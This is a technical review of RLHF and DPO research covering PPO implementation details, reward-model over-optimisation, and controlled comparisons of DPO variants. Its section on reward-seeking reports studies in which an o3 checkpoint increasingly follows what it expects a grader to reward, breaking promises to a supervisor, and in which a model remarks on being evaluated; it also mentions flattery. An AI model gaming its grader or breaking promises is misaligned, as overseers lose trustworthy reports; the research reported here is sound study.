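Some choices that affect PPO's results do not appear in its equations. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's Reddit summarisation pipeline with Pythia models and listed more than 20 such details in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. One is to switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a different probability each time, so the ratio w_t is wrong even before the first update. Another is to give a fixed low score to responses that never finish, because the reward model has not learned to judge them. With these details in place, the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

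An earlier replication of OpenAI's 2019 code found that TensorFlow and PyTorch add Adam's small constant ε at different points in the calculation. With the usual settings, this makes the effective ε about 32 times larger in TensorFlow's first update. PyTorch's early updates were therefore larger where gradients were small, and the policy moved further from its starting point, even with the same learning rate.

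Teams disagree about which implementation details of PPO matter most. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) stresses constraints on how far the policy moves. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) stresses large batches, normalised advantages and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. These findings come from different models and tasks, and nobody has tested most of the details in combination. When PPO does poorly in a comparison with DPO, the cause may therefore be the code rather than the algorithm.

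### Simpler updates

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Back to Basics* how much of PPO language models need. They returned to REINFORCE, a much older algorithm, and treated the whole response as a single action. In their preferred version, RLOO, the policy writes k responses to each prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

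REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) calculates a response's advantage by subtracting the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt. For example, four responses with rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 have advantages of 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33. RLOO needs no critic or clipping, yet it matched or beat PPO on summarisation and dialogue.

Two observations help to explain this. Clipping affected less than 5% of a typical batch, so removing it changed little. PPO also did best with λ at or near 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline, and a baseline can instead be computed from the other responses to the same prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO's safeguards suit policies that start from scratch and receive very noisy updates, whereas an SFT model already puts most of its probability on sensible text. Their tasks involved short responses with one score at the end. A critic may be more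 useful in long tasks, where it matters which of many steps led to the reward.

### Over-optimisation against a proxy

A better optimiser also finds the reward model's mistakes faster. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect using the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters trained on these labels. The researchers then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

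They used PPO and best-of-n sampling, which writes n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

with different values of a and b for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/2b. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, that is a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt.

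For PPO, the peak is where log d = a/b − 1, so a small change in b can shift it substantially. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.30 to 0.25 moves the peak from a divergence of about 106 to about 403. Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy size, and larger proxies had a smaller b.

The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. More data helped after that, but the team found no clean description of how a and b changed with the amount of data. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement over one, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

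Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting a response with a high proxy score then selects equally for reward and noise, so the true reward keeps rising, on average half as much as the proxy score. For the true reward to fall, the proxy must have another kind of error, such as rewarding without limit a feature that becomes harmful in excess.

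The experiments also cast doubt on the usual reason for the KL penalty. At any given divergence, policies trained with a penalty had no better gold scores than policies trained without one. The penalty only made the policies converge earlier, which had a similar effect to stopping training early. PPO's clipping also slows the policy's drift from its starting point, and Gao and colleagues could not explain why it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. They warn that the result may depend on PPO's settings, which they mostly left at the defaults.

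Divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. PPO used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, but the two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted gold scores against proxy scores.

### The same curve in DPO

DPO's implicit reward is also a proxy fitted to limited data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) studied DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 win rates as the measure of true quality. The win rate also rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model.

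The PPO formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic curve in d, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall but do not determine its exact shape. Correcting the loss for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but it did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Length still seems to be part of the problem, because smaller models and models allowed little divergence extrapolated more strongly on length.

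The decline probably happens differently in DPO. When a PPO policy drifts into strange text, that text receives a score and a KL penalty. Offline DPO never samples from the policy, so its loss doesn't directly score or penalize the text the policy generates. Likelihood displacement can move probability to responses outside the dataset, where the preference data provides no direct guidance.

### How much optimisation the data can support

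Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the link to the amount of data that the earlier work lacked. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. They prove that no method trained on M comparisons, with an average divergence of at most K, can improve the expected reward by more than

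$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit on K comes from how much a policy can gain by shifting probability without exceeding a fixed divergence. The limit on M comes from selection, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N normal draws is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Noisy labels do not change this upper bound, and suitable sets of comparisons come within a constant factor of it.

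Because of the logarithm, extra data helps surprisingly little. With p = 1, the gain is at most 4.45σ with 10,000 comparisons and 5.39σ with a million, so a hundred times the data raises the limit by 21%. The divergence worth using also grows slowly, from about 9.9 to 14.5.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, three Qwen3 proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. A curve that grows with the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than curves that grow linearly with M or with the square root of M.

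The theory gives the most a method can achieve, which levels off as K grows, so it does not explain why real policies get worse. It also assumes that one response's reward gives no information about any other's, whereas a real reward model learns features that apply across responses. The parameter p stands in for some of this generalisation, but nobody can look up its value for a given dataset. If comparisons helped only with their own prompt, p in the experiment would be 1/1,000, and the useful divergence would be about 6.4 instead of 13.3. Aouad and colleagues optimised by best-of-n and by reweighting responses, so the law also needs a test with PPO.

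### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs it ranks correctly. In the previous section, the scorer with the higher test score produced less useful labels for DPO. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why something similar should happen in RLHF. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the policy gradient also depends on how far apart they are.

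Suppose a policy gives responses A, B and C equal probability. One reward model ranks all three correctly but with tiny differences in score, while another swaps B and C but spaces the scores widely.

| | A | B | C | Pairs correct | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3 | 2 | 1 | | |
| Accurate model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Less accurate model | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |

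With a learning rate of 1, a gradient step changes each response's logit by its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. One such step raises the mean true reward from 2 to 2.002 with the accurate reward model and to 2.13 with the less accurate one.

Razin, Wang and colleagues prove a general version. The time a policy needs for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance over its own responses, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum tenfold. A reward model that separates one policy's responses well may give nearly equal scores to all of another's, so no single reward model is best for training every policy. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, accuracy alone also did not predict how fast the true reward rose.

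The small example exaggerates the practical problem, because multiplying the accurate model's scores by 100 would fix it. Adam largely cancels a factor that all gradients share, and many implementations already normalise the scores. With a KL penalty, making the scores 100 times smaller has the same effect as making β 100 times larger, so tuning β can also compensate. But multiplying all the scores by one factor cannot help when they are well spread on some prompts and nearly tied on others. Normalising each prompt separately would give the nearly tied prompts more weight, but it would also magnify any noise in the small differences between their scores.

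High variance is not enough by itself, because the policy would have moved just as quickly in the wrong direction if the less accurate model had given its top score to C. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and training data. Their proxies shared an architecture and a source of labels, so the spread of scores may have varied less among them than among the reward models a developer would choose from.

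### Explicit and implicit rewards

A DPO policy can also rank responses by its implicit reward, but this tends to work less well on new data than an explicit reward model, even when both start from the same network and train on the same pairs. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) rejects one plausible explanation, that the policy has the harder job because it must be able to write a good answer as well as recognise one. In one experiment, a model trained on a task with solutions that are easy to check but hard to find learned to check them with its implicit reward, even though it could not produce them.

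They attribute this to how each reward is computed. An explicit reward model processes the finished response and applies one set of weights to the resulting hidden embedding. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the particular tokens in the response.

Suppose the training data labels "Yes" as better than "No", and the test compares "Sure" with "Never". Let the one-dimensional embedding computed after reading each word be 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No", 0.9 for "Sure" and −0.8 for "Never". An explicit reward model with frozen embeddings and a starting weight of zero moves its weight in the direction 1 − (−1) = 2. After a step of size 1, the weight is 2, so the model scores "Sure" at 1.8 and "Never" at −1.6, ranking them correctly.

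If the prompt's embedding is frozen, training the implicit model on the same pair changes only the output vectors of "Yes" and "No". The logits of "Sure" and "Never" do not change, so their implicit rewards remain equal and the model cannot rank them. In a real network the hidden embeddings also change, so training can generalize somewhat to other words. But in the experiments, as predicted, implicit models mostly failed to rank paraphrases of the training responses correctly, whereas explicit models still succeeded.

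The disadvantage of implicit rewards is limited to shifts in wording. When the test data came from a new domain, such as mathematics or code, they matched or outperformed explicit rewards. This account differs from that of Shi and colleagues, who argue that a policy needs more data because it has to account for the reference model as well as the reward. Both explanations could be true, and paraphrasing the test responses while varying the amount of training data would separate the two effects.

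### Policies that learn what the grader wants

A policy can over-optimise a reward model without representing it. For example, it may write longer and longer answers because longer answers scored well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) instead studies reward-seeking, in which the model forms beliefs about its grader and acts on what it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' intentions.

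Their test creates a conflict. They fine-tune one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one coding style and users or developers prefer the opposite. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped. If f is the style and R is how often the model uses it, the result is

$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other does not})-R(\text{other wants } f,\ \text{grader does not})$$

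A positive gap means the model follows the grader. Documents about the grader alone would be ambiguous, since a model might infer that users want the same thing. To validate the method, the team trained one model to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please the developer. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each model was trained to please, but on three other kinds of task the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader.

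Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, while its choices in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. This counts against the simpler explanation that later checkpoints just absorb documents better.

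The next experiment concerned honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task.

| Share of promises broken | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

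The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the higher rate before it was given any documents. The large effect therefore came from the other condition, where documents about a grader that rewards honesty made the model keep its promise. This suggests that the model's honesty depended heavily on which behavior it expected to be rewarded.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks answers. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, including its training data and the scale of its reinforcement learning, so the failure limits how far the o3 finding generalises without contradicting it.

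In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues study more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They introduce trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for quantifying the training pressures behind these changes. They aim to find out which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

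One such pressure may be the variety of the training tasks. A toy model in *Physics of RL* predicts that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be before it dominates, and this relationship follows a power law. This may be because a habit suited to one environment earns reward only there, while attention to the grader can earn reward in all of them.

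Trait selection decomposition deals with reinforcement learning in general, so it should also cover a policy trained against a learned reward model. The o3 results are harder to apply to that case. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, where a program often decides whether an answer passes and the test files may be visible. A policy has fewer clues about a reward model trained on preferences, and it can score well by learning which kinds of answers get high scores. For example, the flattery in a 2025 GPT-4o update could arise without the model reasoning about graders.

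Offline DPO is even further removed, because the policy never receives a score for its own attempts. The training therefore cannot directly reinforce a plan to please the grader unless the chosen responses already contain one. Some evidence from Olmo 3 is consistent with this. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* counts how often the model remarks in its reasoning that it may be under evaluation. These remarks became more common during SFT, fell sharply during DPO and became more common again during RLVR. However, DPO may have taught the model to stop making these remarks without making it less aware of evaluation, and a model can be aware of a test without wanting to please its grader. Applying the contrastive test before and after DPO, and to a PPO run with a learned reward model, would measure the effect of preference training directly.

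## Comparisons of DPO and its variants under equal conditions

DPO has dozens of variants, and most come from papers that report a gain over it. These gains are hard to compare because each paper uses its own starting model, dataset, benchmarks and judge. In a few studies, researchers have trained many variants with the same code and data, so that little besides the loss differs. They must still choose β and the learning rate for each method, and the Qwen3 sweep showed that settings alone can determine whether DPO improves a model.

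### What the variants change

The table shows DPO and four well-known variants. As before, Δ is the margin and ρ is the probability ratio, and a is a response's average log-probability per token. ORPO uses the log-odds o = log(p/(1 − p)), where p = e^a. The subscripts w and l mark the chosen and rejected responses.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βΔ) | |
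| IPO | (Δ − 1/(2β))² | DPO keeps widening the margin when all labels agree |
| SimPO | −log σ(βa_w − βa_l − γ) | DPO's score needs a reference model and differs from the probabilities that generate text |
| KTO | −λ_w σ(β log ρ_w − z) − λ_l σ(z − β log ρ_l) | DPO needs pairs, but some feedback only marks single responses as good or bad |
| ORPO | −a_w − λ log σ(o_w − o_l) | DPO needs a separate SFT stage and a reference model |

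In KTO, z is β times an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model, and z acts as a neutral point. The weights λ_w and λ_l let gains and losses count differently. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces this design to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses.

The losses can treat the same pair differently. In the first section's worked example, the trained policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −38 and the rejected one −45. If the responses have 20 and 30 tokens respectively, their averages per token are −1.9 and −1.5, so SimPO and ORPO score the rejected response higher. DPO treats the pair as partly learned, and IPO with β = 0.1 gives it no gradient.

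### Eight methods under one protocol

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned eight methods separately and compared their best results. For the chat experiments, they trained each model with SFT on UltraChat, a dataset of about 208,000 conversations, and then on UltraFeedback pairs. They tried at least six values of β for each method, usually with four learning rates, but used only one learning rate for SimPO on Llama 3.1 8B. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days.

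Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, normally train a base model in a single stage, with an SFT term in the loss and no β. This single-stage design was ORPO's main selling point. The team moved SFT into a separate stage and added a β that multiplies the log-odds. In a preliminary test on Llama 3.1 8B, the separate stage raised ORPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%.

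The methods differ in how they score a response and in how they use the scores. Pairwise methods train on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, while pointwise methods push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down, each towards its own target. In the table, the Llama columns show length-corrected win rates, and the Qwen column shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, which don't need a judge.

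| Method | Type | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4% | 26.8% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2% | 28.2% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6% | 27.7% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7% | 28.3% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6% | 23.2% | 31.0% |
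| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6% | 20.8% | 30.8% |

No variant clearly beat DPO. ORPO's lead of 1.4 points on the 8B model is small next to the sampling error of about 0.8 points in each win rate. But the four pairwise methods beat the four pointwise ones by an average of 5.1 points on that model, and every pairwise method also beat every pointwise one on Mistral 7B. On the 3B model, the average difference was only 0.5 points.

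The pointwise losses differ from DPO in other ways, and Cal-DPO's loss even includes a pairwise term. The cleanest comparison is between ORPO and ASFT, which use the same score. On the 8B model, the pairwise version did 7.4 points better. DPO and ORPO, which are both pairwise but use different scores, were only 1.4 points apart. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built pairwise and pointwise versions of two further scores and tested them on mathematics. With Qwen2.5 14B, the pairwise versions did better by 2.4 points and 0.9 points.

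With only a tenth of UltraChat used for SFT, the methods typically reached at least 95% of the win rate they had with the full dataset. With 5% or less, DPO and IPO tended to do best, perhaps because their reference model stabilizes training when the initial model is weak.

### Prompt bias

Adding the same amount to both scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, but it changes a pointwise loss. Without β, the preference part of the ASFT loss is

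$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_w)-\log\sigma(-r_l)$$

where r_w and r_l are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose they are 3 and 1. The order is right, and a pairwise loss of −log σ(r_w − r_l) is only 0.13. The ASFT loss is 1.36, mostly because the rejected response scores above zero. Lowering both scores by 2 cuts the ASFT loss to 0.63, although the gap between them is still 2.

Gorbatovski and colleagues define a prompt's bias as the average score of its responses. They argue that pointwise methods use some of a model's capacity to remove this bias, which leaves less for pairs that are hard to rank. The derivation of DPO suggests a related problem, because the term β log Z(x) cancels only in a pairwise loss. A pointwise loss has to treat it as part of the response's quality.

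To test the idea, the team trained tiny networks to score invented responses to 2,000 invented prompts. For about half the prompts, they added the same bonus to both responses. All methods ranked the responses equally well without the bonus. With the bonus, pairwise methods did clearly better in networks with three hidden units, but all methods did about equally well with one unit or more than four.

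Gorbatovski and colleagues see the same pattern in language models. UltraFeedback is hard for a 3B model, so neither type of method has spare capacity. Reddit summarisation is easy, and seven of the eight methods won over 90% of comparisons on it. UltraFeedback is of intermediate difficulty for the 8B model, and this is where wasted capacity does the most harm.

This explanation fits the results, but the team did not measure task difficulty independently, so they could explain any missing gap by calling the task too easy or too hard. In the mathematics experiments, the pairwise lead grew from 0.8 points with Qwen2.5 7B to 1.5 points with the 14B model. To fit the explanation, the task would have to count as hard for the 7B model, although it solved about 80% of the school-level problems. A better test would be to predict, before any training, the model size at which the gap should close.

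### Twenty variants with shared settings

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), Li did about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models without tuning each method. In the largest experiment, Li trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, and Li measured success by accuracy on held-out problems.

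DPO averaged 49.8%, and none of the variants did significantly better. ORPO came closest with 53.9%. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would arise about 1.3% of the time. That would normally count as significant, but with 19 comparisons, at least one is more likely to look significant by chance. Li therefore divided the usual 5% threshold by 19, and ORPO's 1.3% was above the resulting threshold of 0.26%.

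This threshold is very hard to pass with five runs per method. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, so a variant that varied as much would need a lead of about six points to pass. The experiment makes very large gains unlikely, but it cannot rule out gains of three or four points, which many teams would find useful.

ORPO's lead may also be due more to the task than to the loss. DPOP came second, at 53.6%, and both methods add a term that keeps chosen responses likely. In a separate comparison at the same model size, plain SFT on the benchmark's own solutions reached 54.4%, higher than any offline preference method. Training a small model to imitate correct solutions seems to provide most of what it needs for these problems.

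The only significant result was negative, with SimPO averaging 38.2%, but this is weak evidence against the method because SimPO's settings were very unusual. Li used β = 0.1 for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO, and γ = 0.5 for SimPO, which put SimPO's target gap, γ/β, at 5. To reach that gap, the chosen response's tokens would have to be about 150 times as likely, on average, as the rejected response's. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO, the best β was between 0.5 and 20, and the best target gaps they report were at most 0.8.

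A bug also made the data-shuffling code ignore the random seed, so supposedly different runs were identical. Li fixed it and retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. Their ranking did not change, but DPO's accuracy fell from 51.2% in the original runs to an average of 49.1%, and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%. In the experiment with 20 variants, 12 ended with exactly the same loss under all five seeds. Identical runs should also give identical accuracy, yet Li reports some variation in accuracy for every variant. Until someone explains this, the significance tests deserve caution.

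### A ranking that changes with model size

Li also found that the ranking of methods at 1.5B parameters did not hold at 7B. GSM8K's strict scoring requires the answer in a set format. A looser rule searches the response for a number and sometimes picks the wrong one.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
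| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Li calls this a complete reversal of the ranking, although IPO beat KTO at both sizes. SimPO rises from last to first only under the stricter scoring rule. Under the looser rule, it comes fourth and DPO comes first. Li also attributes much of the change to formatting. SFT, however, falls from first to last under both rules.

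The runs differed in training method as well as model size. Li trained all the parameters of the smaller models but trained the 7B models with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. To see whether LoRA caused the change, Li trained a 3B model both ways and got similar scores. But that model is a poor test because, before training, it scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% under the looser rule, so its results mostly reflect formatting.

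The learning rate is another possible cause. It was one millionth throughout, and LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full training. When Kim and colleagues searched for LoRA settings on chat data, every method did best at a rate 20 times as high. SFT improved Li's 7B model by only 0.6 points, possibly because the added parameters had hardly been trained.

The choice of method made little difference outside the training task. At 1.5B parameters, the methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by about half a point on MATH and on three tests of general reasoning. Training on school mathematics barely changed the general reasoning scores, so the small differences there do not show that the methods are interchangeable.

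### Performance at ordinary settings

A team that can do only a few training runs may care more about a method's typical result than its best one. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each log ratio by the response's length. They trained Phi-3 Medium on safety and helpfulness data over a wide grid of settings, using about 86,000 GPU-hours, and evaluated the answers with a reward model.

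At their best settings, the three methods had nearly equal scores. DPO's best model won 47.5% of its comparisons with SimPO's best. When the team instead compared each method's run at the 75th percentile, DPO won 44.3%. DPO did worse relative to SimPO away from their best settings, but the size of the drop depends on the hyperparameter grid. The grid included β values up to 0.5 for DPO, and many DPO runs hardly improved on the SFT model. A grid centred on β = 0.01 might have made DPO look more robust.

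LN-DPO also helps to separate the effects of SimPO's two main changes, correcting for length and removing the reference model, because it makes only the first. Its best model's answers were 16% shorter than DPO's, and its KL divergence from the SFT model was 26% lower, with about the same reward score. SimPO's answers were 23% shorter than DPO's, so the length correction alone may account for much of that reduction.

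In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tested 17 algorithms on different tasks, rewards and settings. By Li's count they made 3,500 runs, about 200 per algorithm, but all at one model size, so they could not check whether the ranking changes with scale. *Back-to-Basics Revisited* tuned 16 RLHF algorithms with extensive sweeps.

### Length, seeds and weak baselines

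Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a variant can score higher by making a model wordier. Correcting for length can change the winner. In the preliminary test by Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO led ORPO by 2.2 points in raw win rate, but ORPO led by 0.7 points in length-corrected win rate. The correction is also imperfect. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* describes PPO models that did well on length-corrected AlpacaEval but were still "extremely yappy".

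Single training runs add a different kind of error. Suppose 20 variants are all as good as DPO, and each is run once with the standard deviation of 2.3 points that Li measured. The best of them is expected to score about 4.2 points above the true average by luck, or 1.9 points with five runs each. Something similar can happen across a field if many teams each try a new loss once and only the successful ones publish.

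A weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is. Ahrabian and colleagues describe a common practice in which researchers tune the new method with a grid search but leave the baseline at its default settings. In experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, tuning β alone raised ASFT's win rate on the 8B model by 8.3 points, more than the 7.4-point gap between the best and worst of the eight methods after tuning.

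Even after a fair search, comparing only the best runs can favor a method whose results vary a lot between settings. ORPO had the highest single win rate on the 8B model, at 28.3%, but averaged over each method's three best settings, ORPO scored 25.7% and DPO 26.2%.

### Gains reported for newer variants

Developers of newer variants have begun to report results over several seeds, as Kim and colleagues do for Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO). They argue that people judge a partial answer by where it is likely to lead and by what the writer could have done instead. RePO therefore adds a term to DPO's score that compares the policy's probabilities for the rest of the response with those of the model that wrote it. DPO ignores this information, so experiments that only reshape the loss do not rule out gains from using it.

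The next table gives their accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, with standard deviations over five seeds.

| Model and benchmark | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, GSM8K | 76.1 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.9 | 79.3 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, MATH | 48.9 ± 0.4 | 54.0 ± 0.4 | 52.6 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 87.7 ± 0.9 | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 89.4 ± 0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH | 56.3 ± 0.2 | 66.7 ± 0.3 | 63.8 ± 0.4 |

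RePO's lead over DPO is larger than the variation between seeds, but the seeds changed only how each trained model sampled its answers. The results therefore show that one RePO model beat one DPO model, and a second training run with either method might narrow or widen the gap.

The tuning was also unequal. In the mathematics experiments, Kim and colleagues searched for good settings only for RePO, which used a learning rate ten times as high as the other methods'. A difference between two of the paper's tables suggests how much this could matter. For the 4B model, the main table gives DPO 56.7% on MATH, while a later table gives 63.7%. RePO scores 65.5% in both, so its lead over DPO is 8.8 points in the main table and 1.8 in the later one.

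KTO's results are harder to dismiss, because Kim and colleagues had no stake in making it look good. In their chat experiments with the 4B model, KTO had a length-corrected win rate of 52.3%, compared with 32.9% for DPO and 55.1% for RePO. If pairwise losses are generally better, KTO should have been at a disadvantage, because it scores each response separately. But DPO ran with β = 0.1 and KTO with β = 0.01, which is in the range where DPO has often done best. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not include KTO among their eight methods, so the most surprising result for any variant still has not been tested with both KTO and DPO properly tuned.

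## Experiments on fixed versus freshly sampled responses

Changing the DPO loss brings small gains at best once every method is well tuned. The source of the responses seems to matter more. In most direct comparisons, online training has produced a better policy than offline training on a fixed set of responses. In online training, a reward model labels fresh responses from the current policy.

This is puzzling because the reward model often learns from the same preference pairs that DPO would use. In that case, it contains no information about human preferences beyond what is in the pairs. The new responses don't add any either, since no person has judged them. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about its source.

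### The gap at equal divergence

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) investigated the puzzle experimentally in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. As in the earlier work on over-optimisation, a "gold" model, here with 11 billion parameters, replaced human labellers. It labelled pairs of responses from four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena. They trained offline policies directly on these pairs. For online training, they trained a smaller proxy model on the same pairs, then used it to label responses that the policy generated during training. Both methods used the IPO loss, and the policies had 770 million parameters.

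The team plotted each policy's win rate, judged by the gold model, against its KL divergence from the SFT model. For both online and offline policies, the win rate rose and then fell as divergence grew, but online policies generally did better at the same divergence. They also reached a higher peak on all four datasets, though the lead was smaller on harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Poor offline tuning is unlikely to explain the lead, because the offline results came from a sweep over learning rates, values of β and run lengths, while the online runs used a single setting. However, all the prompts came from the training data, so the lead might differ on new ones.

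Online training might outperform offline training because it sees a wider variety of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run almost exactly. After shuffling, the pairs were hardly better than the ordinary offline data, except on Chatbot Arena. Light shuffling did not reduce performance. The timing of the pairs therefore matters as well as their variety.

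Offline training barely improved on the SFT model even when the final online policy wrote both responses in each pair, so poor responses do not seem to explain its weakness. It also did badly when one response came from an early online policy and the other from a late one, even though the two differed widely in quality. It worked best when at least one response came from the SFT model or a model close to it. These results fit poorly with the DPO experiments in which improving the chosen responses helped a great deal. The different loss, the much smaller policies or the narrow style of a heavily optimised policy could explain the conflict.

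Ranking accuracy does not seem to be the cause either, although the proxy model ranked pairs more accurately than the offline policies did. Among offline policies, accuracy had little relation to the win rate. The online policies wrote better answers but ranked fewer than half of the original pairs correctly.

Replacing IPO with plain SFT on the better response of each pair still left a gap between online and offline training on most datasets. With SFT, however, the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training. A possible reason is that IPO, unlike SFT, also lowers the probability of rejected responses. Shuffling moves some responses sampled late in training to the start, when the policy is unlikely to write them, which could cause the squeezing effect. The gap between online and offline training shrank only slowly as policies grew, up to 11 billion parameters.

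### Tuned PPO and data coverage

DPO outperformed PPO in the original DPO experiments, but Xu and colleagues found the reverse after improving their PPO implementation. The two methods differ in their optimiser as well as in whether they train on fixed or freshly sampled responses, so comparing them cannot isolate the value of fresh samples.

The other study concerns coverage, which is how much of the range of possible responses the data includes. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that Song and colleagues proved that DPO and IPO need broader coverage than RLHF does, because without it they cannot keep the policy close to the reference model.

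Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C with probability one third each, and the data only compares A with B. A policy with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% has the same offline DPO loss as one with 3%, 1% and 96%, because A is three times as likely as B in both. Their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.15 and 0.91, so RLHF's KL penalty would be larger for the second policy, which has shifted towards C.

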